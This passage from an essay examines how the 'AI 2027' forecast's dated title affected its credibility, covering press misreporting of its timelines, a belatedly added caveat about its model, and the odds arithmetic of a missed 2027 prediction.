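Yudkowsky has charged that putting 2027 in the title sacrificed credibility. The press coverage gives his charge some support. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and several other outlets had implied that it was confident about 2027, and had compared its old most likely year with a new median. Part of the reported delay was therefore only the difference between a mode and a median. In a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts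 have changed since AI 2027*, the project said it had written to each publication and that the only one to reply denied any error.

The group says in its defence that it never claimed to be confident and that it stated its uncertainty several times in the original. It has since added a paragraph to the foreword to make this clearer, though few people who hear the title will read the foreword. It also admits that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently, which makes the journalists' mistake easier to understand.

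Lifland faced a similar choice about the model. When critics suggested adding a prominent warning that the model relied on intuitive guesses, he hesitated because he feared people outside his community would conclude it was useless. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The warning appeared in December 2025, eight months after publication and long after most of the attention had passed.

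Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website, and its authors had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The commenter who had found the model disappointing conceded that the forecast "did end up as good propaganda if nothing else". Another replied that this was no consolation, because people with real reasons for a belief shouldn't need to mislead anyone to spread it, though he wasn't accusing AI 2027 of lying. In the comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a participant who had worked on the project argued that few accessible works try as hard as AI 2027 to be persuasive only if their claims are true.

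The attention probably did some good. It drew critics like titotal, who would otherwise have ignored the model, and it got people to discuss whether superintelligence could arrive within a few years, a possibility they had never considered. But a less specific title might have achieved much of this, and nobody can say how much including the year added.

The drawback of the title was easier to foresee. In June 2025, Lifland's revised models gave a superhuman coder a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so the most likely result was that none would arrive by then. If we compare a forecast of 30% with a sceptic's 5%, that result would shift the odds by less than 1.4 to 1 in the sceptic's favour, while an arrival in time would shift them by 6 to 1 in favour of the forecast. Most people who remember only the title won't do this calculation. If there is no superhuman coder on 1 January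 2028, they will say that the forecast failed, and the authors will have to explain again that 2027 was only the most likely year.
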